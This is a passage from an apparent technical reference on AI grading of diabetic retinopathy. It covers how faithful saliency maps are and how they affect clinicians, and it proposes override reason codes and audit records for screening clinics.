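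Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the weight-randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), guided backpropagation gave similar maps even after all the network's weights had been randomised, because it behaves much like an edge detector. On a retinal photograph, an edge detector would trace the blood vessels and outline the haemorrhages, so a clinician might find such maps very convincing.

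Passing the tests shows that Grad-CAM's maps change when the model changes, but they can still highlight the wrong place. Each cell in the last layer depends on pixels well outside its own square of the image, so a lesion can affect a cell whose square doesn't contain it.

Different methods can also disagree about the same image. *From Pixels to Explanations* (Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues, 2026) cites work on retinopathy models in which several methods gave conflicting explanations for one photograph. When two maps conflict, at most one can fully account for what the model used. The review for radiologists warns against choosing the map that matches clinical intuition, since that would only confirm what the clinician already thought.

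Even when a map is faithful, the highlighted region may contain a valid sign that the clinician doesn't recognise. Laser treatment for proliferative retinopathy, for example, leaves scars across the retina. Sayres and colleagues report in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* that ophthalmologists frequently missed these scars. A clinician searching for new vessels might think a map that highlights the scars is marking the wrong area, although the scars are good evidence that the eye has had proliferative disease.

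A model can also be right when it relies on something that isn't a sign of disease. The review for radiologists describes models that detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Most patients with such a drain have, or recently had, a collapsed lung, so the model is often right about them. A radiologist who rejected its output because the map highlighted the drain would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. The map would still give the hospital a good reason to stop relying on the model, since it may miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

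Accepting a grade because its map looks plausible is no safer than rejecting one because its map looks strange. The number of haemorrhages can decide between "moderate" and "severe", and a map that highlights several real ones doesn't give a count, so the grade can still be wrong. A clinician who learns to reject grades with strange maps may also learn to accept grades with sensible ones, and would then miss such errors.

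### How often right grades come with off-target maps

*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared saliency maps with lesions that experts had outlined in 49 photographs that showed retinopathy and that the model had classified correctly. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on a lesion in 6 of the 49 (12.2%) and never on a microaneurysm. HiResCAM, a variant that keeps a separate gradient for each cell instead of averaging them, hit a lesion in 8 (16.3%). The difference was not statistically significant.

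All 49 classifications were correct, so a clinician who rejected each one whose Grad-CAM map was brightest outside a lesion would have made 43 wrong overrides.

Verma and colleagues also measured overlap with the Dice score, which is 1 when the highlighted area and the lesions match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap at all. The average was 0.126 for Grad-CAM and almost the same for HiResCAM. A coarse map can score this low even when it highlights the right place. Their model produced a 16 × 16 grid, so each cell covered 14 × 14 pixels. If a microaneurysm were 2 × 2 pixels and the map highlighted exactly the cell that contained it, the Dice score would be only 0.04.

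The brightest-point test is also strict, because a map that highlights the area right beside a lesion counts as a miss. A clinician would probably call some of those 43 maps plausible. Verma and colleagues' model was also fairly weak on its own test data, with an area under the curve of 0.758 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a stronger model might produce better maps. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with *DRetNet* (2025), which claims that Grad-CAM consistently highlights microaneurysms in retinal photographs. It supports the maps with clinicians' ratings of relevance, which rose from 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 when the system included the maps, but clinicians can rate a map highly without checking where its brightest point falls.

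Maps do much better in some other kinds of imaging. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) found that Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the lesion in 91% of 912 images. The few missed lesions were typically under 3 mm wide or had low contrast. In mammography, the review for radiologists cites scores of 41% for Grad-CAM and 30% and 35% for two of its variants. Lesion size probably explains part of the gap between lungs and eyes, although the studies also used different models and experts.

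These rates determine how much an off-target map should worry a clinician. Suppose a model grades 100 eyes as diseased and gets 20 wrong. Suppose also that every wrong grade comes with an off-target map, the most favourable assumption for using maps to find errors. If 88% of the right grades also have off-target maps, as in the strict test by Verma and colleagues, then about 70 right grades and 20 wrong ones have them. A grade with an off-target map would have a 22% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before anyone looked at the map.

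An off-target map is stronger evidence of an error if such maps are rare among right grades. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correctly classified chest X-rays and found that 5% did not even partly match the expected abnormality. If 5% of 80 right grades and half of 20 wrong ones had off-target maps, 4 right grades and 10 wrong ones would have them. A grade with an off-target map would then have a 71% chance of being wrong.

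The figure of one half is invented, because the clinicians reviewed heatmaps only from images that the model had classified correctly. *TrustNet*, a 2026 stroke study, compares maps from right and wrong outputs and finds more misplaced highlights when the model was wrong, but it uses only six images. A clinic that wants to use maps to catch errors would need to measure how often its own software misplaces highlights when the grade is right and when it is wrong, using a few hundred images whose true grades it knows. The person who judges whether each map is plausible shouldn't know whether the grade was right.

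### What maps do to readers

The best evidence from eye screening comes from an older experiment by Sayres and colleagues, in which nine ophthalmologists read 1,804 retinal photographs unaided, with the AI grade, or with the AI grade and an integrated-gradients map. Three retina specialists had determined the reference grades. The results below are for photographs with disease.

| Reader | Exact grade correct |
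|---|---|
| Ophthalmologist alone | 47.5% |
| AI alone | 57.5% |
| Ophthalmologist with AI grade | 56.9% |
| Ophthalmologist with AI grade and map | 61.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grade. The map added nothing for most photographs, but it helped when the model was uncertain about a case with some retinopathy, when image quality was poor, and when a proliferative case had signs that readers often missed.

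Islam and colleagues treat low image quality as a reason to reject the grade. But in the experiment by Sayres and colleagues, saliency maps helped with poor images, and they may have done so by drawing attention to faint signs that were worth a second look. If so, clinicians would have a reason to search a poor image more carefully before rejecting its grade.

Newer research is less encouraging about heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI outputs. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. But trust is useful only if clinicians withdraw it when the AI is wrong, and just six studies explicitly tested this. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, and two found no effect or mixed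 effects.

One of the two successful studies showed clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. Neither relied on ordinary heatmaps. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's suggestions on cases where it was deliberately made to give the wrong answer. In the other, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the system gave them more detailed explanations.

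The larger studies in the review also separate the effect of the map from that of the AI's answer. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes prompted by the maps were incorrect. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

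Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical scores, did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. Researchers had drawn the explanations by hand, so the coarseness of Grad-CAM can't explain the result. Even a well-drawn map doesn't seem to prompt radiologists to question the AI's suggestion.

In the lung study, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM maps. But they read each scan first without the map and then with it, so part of the gain may come from seeing the scan twice. The study also had no condition that showed them only the AI's answer, so its results can't show how much the map contributed.

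Average accuracy can also rise while some readers get worse. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, explanations raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 did worse.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found similar variation when ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of the image with earlier examples cut it to 14.3, which was not a significant further change, and some clinicians did worse with them. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped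 tended to be the ones who improved, so a clinic might do well to let each reader switch the maps off.

### Models that compute with their maps

Grad-CAM makes its map after the model has produced a grade, so the map may not show what the grade was based on. Some models avoid this problem by calculating the grade from the map. A sparse BagNet, for example, divides a 512 × 512 retinal photograph into overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels. It scores each patch for evidence of retinopathy, averages the scores and converts the average into a probability.

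The map consists of these patch values. A patch with a value of zero added nothing to the average, so the clinician can see exactly where the model's evidence came from. Training also penalises the model for spreading evidence over many patches, which leaves most of the map near zero. Each patch covers about 6% of the photograph's width, compared with 14% for a cell in MultiRetNet's 7 × 7 grid.

One sparse BagNet was trained to separate healthy eyes from those with any retinopathy. Three ophthalmologists then marked the lesions on 65 photographs, and 96% of the regions that the model highlighted most strongly contained a marked lesion. On other datasets the figure ranged from 66% to almost 97%, with the lowest from a dataset where experts had marked only some types of lesion.

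These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12% that Verma and colleagues found, because a lesion anywhere in the highlighted region counted as a hit. They also don't cover lesions that the model failed to highlight. But a clinician could use such a map to check the model's evidence one region at a time.

Six ophthalmologists then graded photographs in three ways, with 60 photographs each time. A third of the eyes were healthy, a third had mild disease and a third had moderate disease. The developers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on 15 of every 60.

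| Help given | Correct, all photographs | Correct, mild disease | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 seconds |
| AI answer and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 seconds |
| AI answer, confidence and highlighted regions | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 seconds |

The clearest benefit of the highlighted regions was speed. They also seemed to help with mild disease, but the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, neither kind of help had a significant effect on accuracy. This is more reassuring than the mammography experiments, in which wrong suggestions seriously harmed accuracy, but a study of six readers, each grading 15 such photographs, could easily miss a moderate effect. Three of the six readers were also on the research team. The developers had warned the readers that some highlighted regions might be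 healthy, and a clinic using such a model should probably give the same warning.

A similar idea works with transformers, a newer type of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer that shows the contribution of each image patch. The model's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

Building the map into the calculation supports only the assumption that the map shows what the model used. The grade may still be right, because the highlighted patch may contain a sign that the clinician doesn't recognise, or the model may have learned a shortcut that gives the correct answer. The sparse BagNet suits early retinopathy because the lesions are small and local, but its developers expect poorer explanations in advanced disease, where lesions can cover large parts of the retina.

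### A reason to look again

A Grad-CAM map should prompt a clinician to look at the image again, but it shouldn't justify an override unless the image also supports it. The retinal tests so far suggest that off-target maps are common even when the grade is correct, and no one has shown that they are much more common when it is wrong. If an override form accepted "off-target localisation" as a sufficient reason, a clinician could cancel a referral without stating what she saw in the eye.

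A clinician can ask herself whether she would still reject the grade if the saliency map were hidden. If she would, her reason comes from the image and she can record it; otherwise, the map alone is changing the patient's care.

When the map is coarse, the clinician should search the whole image again at full resolution, because the lesion may be beside the bright area or in a part that the map leaves dark. The model received a version only 224 pixels wide, so she may see details in the original that were missing from the model's input. With a sparse BagNet, the highlighted regions are the evidence that raised the model's score. If she examines each one and finds nothing, she has a much better case for an override than she would with a coarse map.

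For Eye B, a better test than the map is to have the technician repeat the OCT scan and then run the model again. If the new scan is properly registered and the AI grade changes to "no retinopathy", the bad region probably caused the original grade. If the model still gives "non-proliferative" a probability of about 0.95, the bad region wasn't necessary for that grade, and the clinician should go back to the photograph and look for a microaneurysm. The same test works for a speck of dirt on the lens or a reflection in the photograph.

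The repeat scan takes a few minutes if the patient is still in the clinic, and that delay matters less than a missed or unnecessary referral. If the patient has gone home, the clinician has to rely on the photograph, which graders traditionally use to judge the severity of retinopathy anyway. A sharp photograph with no lesions would justify her override, whatever the OCT map highlighted. If the photograph is too poor to rule out disease, she has no basis for "no retinopathy" and should refer the patient, as she would for any ungradable eye.

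## Reason codes for overrides

A reason code is a fixed, machine-readable category that states why a clinician overrode the AI grade. A clinic that knows only how often its staff reject grades can't tell whether the cause is a dirty camera lens or a model that misses microaneurysms. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that radiologists in Moscow disagreed with a mammography model in 1,745 of 8,406 responses (20.8%). A developer with only that figure would not know which errors to fix.

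Islam and colleagues list three reason codes in their description of the override: low image quality, off-target localisation and anatomical implausibility. They mention a fourth, clinician disagreement, only in their plans for future work. They don't define the codes, and nobody has tested whether clinicians could apply them.

### What the four codes assert

| Code | Subject | How to check it | What should follow |
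|---|---|---|---|
| Low image quality | The photograph or the OCT scan | A second person rates the image without seeing the AI grade | A new image, or referral if nobody can get one |
| Off-target localisation | The saliency map | An expert marks the lesions, and someone compares them with the map | A fault report and another look at the image |
| Anatomical implausibility | Unclear: either the map or the model's output | Depends on the meaning | A fault report |
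| Clinician disagreement | The clinician's own reading | Another clinician reads the image independently | Arbitration if the patient's referral depends on it |

The code for low image quality has to specify which image is poor, because a clinician can still grade retinopathy from the photograph if only the OCT scan is bad. Islam and colleagues are inconsistent about what she should do after rejecting the AI grade. In one passage she replaces it with her own grade, and in another she retakes the image or refers the patient on other evidence. Only the second approach makes sense when the photograph is unreadable.

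Islam and colleagues give examples of off-target maps, such as those that highlight the edge of the image, lens artefacts or tissue outside the retina. A developer could use reports of these maps, but an off-target map alone shouldn't be enough to cancel a referral.

"Anatomical implausibility" could mean that the map highlights tissue where retinopathy can't occur, which would duplicate the previous code. It could also mean that the model's outputs contradict each other. MultiRetNet grades retinopathy and macular oedema separately, so it could report oedema in an eye that it grades as free of retinopathy, although none of the 289 eyes without retinopathy in the Dhaka data had oedema. Software can detect that contradiction before a clinician opens the case, so the form doesn't need a code for it.

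The reason code "Clinician disagreement" adds almost no information, because it applies whenever a clinician thinks the grade is wrong. It also does not show who is right. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultants were right in 145 of the 319 readings where they and the AI differed (45%), and junior residents in 278 of 838 (33%). *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found 86 cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 (88%). The children had a rare bone disease, which may have made the AI's task harder, but agreement among five readers is also much better evidence than one reader's opinion.

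### Where the list fails

A blurred photograph may well produce an off-target map, in which case two codes apply. One clinician might report the blur and get a new photograph, while another might report the map and send a fault report to a developer who can't fix the blur. Eye B has the same problem, because its map highlights a badly registered part of the OCT scan. If a form accepts only one code, it should be the code for the earliest cause, which in both cases is the bad image.

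Suppose a technician labels a photograph of the left eye as the right. The AI can grade the photograph correctly, but the grade will still go into the wrong eye's record. None of the four codes fits, and "clinician disagreement" would be false because the clinician agrees with the model. She can usually detect the mistake from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, because the disc lies on the nose side of the retina's centre. The clinic should correct the label and check the other eye for the opposite mistake, but it shouldn't count the case as a model error.

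The list also has no code for diseases that the model doesn't screen for. If a clinician sees signs of glaucoma in an eye that MultiRetNet grades as "no retinopathy", the grade is right but the patient still needs a referral. If the form let her refer the patient only by changing the retinopathy grade, she would have to enter a false grade.

MultiRetNet processes each pair of images separately and keeps no record of earlier visits. The clinician may know that last year's photograph showed new vessels, or that the patient is pregnant, which can make retinopathy worsen quickly. The clinician might then want to see the patient sooner without disputing the model's findings from today's images. Medication alerts have a similar weakness in that they often don't account for facts about the patient that reduce the risk, as Reese, Wright and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the specificity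 of drug-drug interaction alerts*.

Finally, a reader can agree with the grade and still not refer the patient. A doctor used to the Mexican guidelines would send a moderate case back to primary care, even in a clinic that follows the international table. Retraining the model would not help, because the disagreement is over referral policy. The clinic can recognise such cases only if the form records the grade and the referral separately. Pinto and colleagues suspected that a lack of standard protocols explained some of the differences between GPs in Navarre, and a code for differing referral rules would have let them count those cases.

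### Newer schemes

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose five types of override, each with its own remedy:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't, so the developer should add that information to the inputs.
- **Judgment:** she has the same information and reaches a different conclusion, so the override should help correct the model.
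- **Workflow:** she agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools, so the developer should leave the model alone.
- **Protocol:** a local rule takes precedence, so the system should take the rule into account.
- **Capability:** she lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation, so she may need support.

The "context" and "protocol" categories fill two of the gaps in MultiRetNet's list. However, Singh and colleagues designed their scheme for managing chronic disease, so it has no category for bad images. They work for a company, Altitude, and have not yet published any tests of the scheme.

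"Capability" would not work as an option on a form, because few graders would tick a box saying they can't recognise beaded veins. Singh and colleagues accept that clinicians don't label their overrides this way and propose inferring the type from patterns in the data. In their example, 35 of 50 doctors reject a correct recommendation because they don't feel able to carry it out. A system that treats these overrides as corrections may stop making the recommendation. Something similar could happen in eye screening, where the GPs in Navarre were wrong in nearly all the borderline overrides that an ophthalmologist reviewed. Software trained on those overrides would have learned to miss disease.

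The closest thing to a standard for imaging is *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a trial-use specification from IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), which writes specifications for connecting hospital systems. Under AIRA, a person or a machine accepts or rejects each AI result, with no degrees of severity. IHE thinks severity might interest developers, regulators and hospital quality teams but would be of little use to imaging physicians. AIRA reuses an older label for rejected results, "Rejected for Quality Reasons". A screening clinic would need more detail, because this label could mean either that the AI misgraded a good photograph or that the photograph was blurred.

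Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was and add an optional short comment. They were tired of repeated false alarms on chest X-rays from things like nipple shadows and heart monitor leads.

False alarms from AI often have a few recurring causes. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, software for detecting neck fractures raised 14 false alarms. Six came from degenerative changes, three from old fractures and three from image artefacts. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* lists shadows from the nipple and shoulder blade, and blood vessels seen end-on, as causes. Dust on the lens and reflections can cause similar errors in retinal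 photographs. A "look-alike" code, with a mark on the image, would give the developer examples to work on.

### Two million reasons for ignoring drug alerts

Hospitals have used override reasons in prescribing for much longer than in AI screening. When a doctor orders two drugs that can interact, the software shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list.

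*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of data from ten US sites. Doctors and other users overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts and gave a coded reason for about 2 million of those overrides. The sites offered 177 different reasons in total. Two sites had three options each, while another had 100.

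| Category | Share of all reasons given | Sites with such a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 5.1% | 3 |
| Nothing to do with drug interactions | 4.2% | 7 |
| Six other categories | 6.6% | 2–4 each |

One site supplied 66% of the reasons, so these shares mostly reflect that site's list and its prescribers' habits. The category chosen most often wasn't available at half of the sites.

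Wright and colleagues object to several features of the lists. Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because a site used one list for every kind of alert. Prescribers still chose irrelevant reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", almost 85,000 times. Other reasons described a planned action but did not start it. A doctor could select "will monitor" and then forget to order the blood test, and only one site had linked any of these reasons to an order. Selecting "defer to pharmacist" did not necessarily notify a pharmacist.

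Choosing a reason doesn't make an override appropriate. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020) reviewed 564 overrides at an academic health centre against criteria set in advance. They judged 45.4% appropriate, but that average is misleading because they reviewed all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts and only 371 of the 15,125 others. Only one of the 193 was appropriate, compared with 68.7% of the 371. If those 371 were representative of the 15,125, about 68% of all the overrides were appropriate.

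In the reviewed cases where the patient received the drug, adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. An eye clinic should therefore review every override that cancels an urgent referral and only a sample of the rest. An average across all overrides could hide the few that might lead to a patient losing their sight.

Some of the experience with drug alerts doesn't apply to image grading. A doctor can agree that two drugs interact and still prescribe them because the patient needs both, so "benefit outweighs risk" explains a treatment decision without disputing the alert. A clinician who changes "non-proliferative" to "no retinopathy" disputes a fact about the eye, which another reader can check. Codes such as "benefit outweighs risk" make sense only when the clinician keeps the grade and changes the referral. Drug alerts also interrupt prescribers,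 who dismiss most of them, so their reasons may reflect more irritation than those of a clinician who has just studied an image.

Some override reasons call for a follow-up action, and the software should link each of them to that action. A clinician who selects "image unreadable" should get a button that orders a new photograph, and a request for a second opinion should put the case in a named person's queue.

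### How to design the form

The hardest question is whether to require a reason. In the study by Wright and colleagues, reasons were optional at eight sites, and prescribers gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides, depending on the site. The lowest and highest rates both came from sites with only three options, so a short list doesn't guarantee answers. At the two sites that required a reason, prescribers always gave one, but nobody knows how many chose carelessly. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prescribers who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters.

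Requiring a reason also makes disagreeing with the AI slower than agreeing, which could encourage automation bias. The best compromise is probably to require one code only when the override changes the patient's referral or its urgency, and to save the clinician's new grade before asking. The list should include "can't give a reason", so that a hurried clinician doesn't have to choose a false one. A clinic could also ask for a reason after a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing isn't always quicker.

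A menu of override reasons works better than a free-text box. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared an old form with free text and a new form with set reasons, both used by 20 prescribers in a simulated clinic. With the new form, the number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three, and prescribers rated it as more efficient. But five had trouble finding the new mechanism at first, and three thought they couldn't override the alert. The new form also changed the timing and navigation, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement. A menu written by experts will also contain mostly sensible reasons, so a prescriber can choose a sensible one without having thought of it beforehand.

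Free text is still useful for discovering what the menu lacks. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, prescribers typed more than 1,150 different reasons for ordering drugs outside the hospital's approved list, according to *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts* (2015). A pharmacist and a physician sorted them into nine categories. This is a good way to build a first list, but it is too laborious to repeat every month. Wright and colleagues left free text out of their study partly because it often contained patients' details and sometimes passwords.

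An "other" option doesn't solve the problem. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of alerts in primary care, prescribers chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and explained only 18 of those 98. Six of the 18 comments mentioned that another clinician had recommended the drug, which suggests that the list needed an option for this. The problem is worse when the list is too short. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their category for a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. It reports only two specific reasons, that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding and that the resident trusted the AI over her first judgment. The remaining 67 of 216 changes (31%) fell under "other or unclear". An optional comment box is useful, but a clinic should also ask a few people who chose "other"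 what they meant.

Several codes can apply at once, so a form could ask for one main reason and allow extra tags. Letting clinicians tick any combination would be simpler to build but harder to analyse, because even four codes can produce 15 combinations. The form should also record the reason separately from the next step, because the same step could follow from several different reasons. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often said they would order more tests if an AI contradicted them, while others would ask a colleague or look through the patient's records.

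Nobody seems to have measured how the order of options affects the choice of override reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users select the top item, but they had no data on what the screens looked like. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%), followed by "will adjust dose as recommended" (16.9%). *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported the same two reasons in the same order at a hospital in Saudi Arabia (33% and 27.1%). This pattern could come from similar menus, or prescribers in different countries may think alike.

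To test whether a reason code's position in the list affects how often clinicians choose it, a clinic could give half of its clinicians the list in reverse order. If clinicians choose a code more often when it is at the top, some of them are choosing by position. Each clinician should keep the same order throughout the test, since a menu that changes every time would be slow and annoying to use.

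The form shouldn't select a reason in advance. Clinicians would probably leave some wrong default codes in place, just as the trainee eye doctors left some wrongly drafted findings in their notes. If software preselects "image unreadable" whenever its quality score is low, the recorded reasons will partly reflect that score instead of the clinician's judgment. The software can save the score automatically and leave the reason blank for the clinician to fill in.

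### A revised list

The list below is original to this reference and has not been tested. It is designed for a form that records the grade and the referral separately.

| Code | What the clinician asserts | How to check it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image unreadable | This photograph or scan can't support a grade | A second person rates its quality without seeing the AI grade | Retake it; refer the patient if that fails |
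| Wrong eye, patient or visit | The image belongs to another record | Compare the labels, the optic disc and the appointment | Correct the record and run the model again if needed |
| No lesion, or a look-alike | The model found disease where there is none | Another reader searches the image; the clinician marks any look-alike | Replace the grade; report look-alikes that recur |
| Missed lesion | The model overlooked a sign of retinopathy or oedema | Another reader examines the marked place | Replace the grade and follow the new one |
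| Different severity | The disease is real, but the grade is too high or too low | Another reader applies the written criteria | Arbitration if the referral changes |
| Other eye disease | The patient needs care for something the model doesn't grade | A specialist examines the finding | Keep the AI grade and refer for the other disease |
| Information outside the images | An earlier image, a treatment or the patient's history matters | Look up the named record | Change the plan, and the grade only if necessary |
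| Different referral rule | The grade is right, but the recommended action isn't | Compare both with the clinic's guideline | Correct the rule or train the reader |
| Can't give a reason | The clinician doubts the result but can't explain why | Another clinician reads the image independently | Second opinion |

"Off-target map" becomes a tag that a clinician can add to any code but can't use alone. For Eye B, she would choose "no lesion, or a look-alike" and add tags for the off-target map and the badly registered scan. If she couldn't judge the photograph either, she would choose "image unreadable", and the form would block her from entering "no retinopathy".

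Nine codes are a lot for a busy clinician, so the form can show only the ones that fit her change. If she lowers a grade, it can hide "missed lesion". If she keeps the grade and changes only the referral, it can hide every code that disputes the grade. This follows Wright and colleagues' advice to offer a small number of reasons tailored to the alert.

A clinic without OCT or referral software may need fewer codes. MultiRetNet merges mild and moderate disease, so "different severity" would be useless for a dispute between the two. A clinician who sees only microaneurysms and wants a recall instead of a referral should use "different referral rule".

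### Testing whether clinicians choose the same code

If two clinicians override the same grade for the same reason but choose different codes, the totals will be misleading. Some of the medication codes were so ambiguous that Wright and colleagues had to ask the sites what they meant. "Clinical judgement", for instance, went into the category "not clinically significant", although a prescriber could have chosen it for many different reasons.

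The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which both clinicians chose the same code, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from how often each clinician uses each code. Suppose two clinicians code the same 100 overrides, and each chooses "different severity" for 80 and "missed lesion" for 20. If they agree on 70 cases, $p_o$ is 0.70. Since $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, kappa is only (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

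A clinic should run two tests, because clinicians can differ over what a code means or over why they rejected the AI's grade. In the first test, clinicians read short written explanations of past overrides and choose a code for each. Low agreement means the definitions are unclear, and the clinic should rewrite or merge the codes that people confuse. In the second, two clinicians independently grade the same images with the same AI output, and the clinic compares their codes for the AI grades that both reject. If clinicians agree on the written explanations but not on the images, the definitions are probably clear and the clinicians have different reasons for rejecting the same grade.

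Even perfect agreement between clinicians wouldn't prove that a code was the real reason for an override. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warns that override reports don't always capture all the factors behind a decision, and two tired clinicians may both choose "image unreadable" because it's easy to defend. The clinic can check that code by having someone who hasn't seen the AI grade or the override rate whether the same photographs are readable. If most of them are, the clinic should ask the clinicians what they objected to.

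## Audit records and prediction identifiers

A reason code is useful only if the clinic can tell which AI output the clinician rejected. The code "No lesion, or a look-alike" in a patient's notes could refer to an output for either eye, for last year's photograph, or from a model the clinic has since replaced. An audit record is a stored, time-stamped account of what the model produced and what the clinician saw and did. Every entry should carry a prediction identifier, a unique label for one run of one model version on one input.

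### Why a patient or image number isn't enough

A patient number can't identify a single prediction, because most patients have two eyes to grade and come back every year. An image number doesn't work either, because MultiRetNet uses two images for each prediction and neither image's number identifies the whole input. If a technician repeats Eye B's OCT scan and runs the model again, the same photograph is used for two predictions, which may have different grades.

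The result for the same images can also change if a clinic updates its model and reruns them, or if it moves a threshold. An oedema probability of 0.40 is negative at a threshold of 0.50 and positive at 0.30. If the clinic lowers the threshold in this way and overwrites the old result, a clinician who accepted "no oedema" will appear to have accepted "oedema". The new result needs its own identifier and a link to the old one, even if the software reuses the stored probabilities.

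The software should create each prediction's identifier when the model runs. If the override form created it, the clinic would have no identifiers for predictions that clinicians accepted or never opened, and couldn't calculate what share they overrode. A long random number works well. The identifier shouldn't contain a patient's name or date of birth, because it will appear in fault reports to the developer.

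Each output also needs its own label under the prediction identifier, because a clinician may reject MultiRetNet's retinopathy grade but accept its oedema result.

### What to store

The table lists what a clinic would need to reconstruct a decision. A hash is a short identifying code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single pixel of a photograph changes its hash.

| Item | What to store | Why it matters |
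|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Number and hash of each image, which eye, time of capture | Reveals a swapped or altered image |
| Model version | Versions of the model and of the software that prepares the images | An update to either can change the grade |
| Probabilities | All of them, unrounded | The grade alone doesn't show how close the alternatives were |
| Predictive entropy | The value and the base of the logarithm | Eye B's value is 0.22 with natural logarithms and 0.32 with base 2 |
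| Thresholds | The oedema and routing thresholds in force at the time | The same probability can give a different result |
| Saliency map | The picture on the screen, the values behind it and the class it explains | A later copy may look different |
| Display | What appeared on the screen, and when | The clinician can't have relied on a map she never opened |
| Reader | Personal account and role | A trainee's override may need a different follow-up from a consultant's |
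| Grades | First grade, final grade and referral | Only the first grade can show whether the AI changed her mind |
| Reason | Code, tags and comment | Separates a bad image from a model error |
| Routing | Who received the case, and under which rule | Shows whether a second reader was involved |
| Later outcome | Repeat image, specialist's finding or arbitration, with its date | Nobody can tell on the day whether the override was correct |

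A registry that collects results from many hospitals may hold much less. *Assess AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) describes the data that hospitals send to the American College of Radiology's registry for monitoring AI. Hospitals send only reports with final status. A final report can show that the radiologist and the AI disagreed, but not whether the radiologist held a different view before seeing the AI's output. A hospital that wants to know this has to keep its own record of the radiologist's first reading.

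### The record for Eye B

In the example log below, the clinic locks the clinician's first grade before showing her the AI grade. The identifier, times, version number, oedema probability and thresholds are invented.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details for prediction P-204 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | The model runs | Hashes of the photograph and OCT scan; model version 1.2; probabilities 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01; AI grade "non-proliferative"; oedema probability 0.08, threshold 0.50 |
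| 2 | 09:02:12 | The routing rule runs | Entropy 0.22, below the threshold of 0.60; ordinary queue |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | A grader opens the images | Her account and role; both images on screen, no AI grade |
| 4 | 09:15:20 | She locks her first grade | "No retinopathy" |
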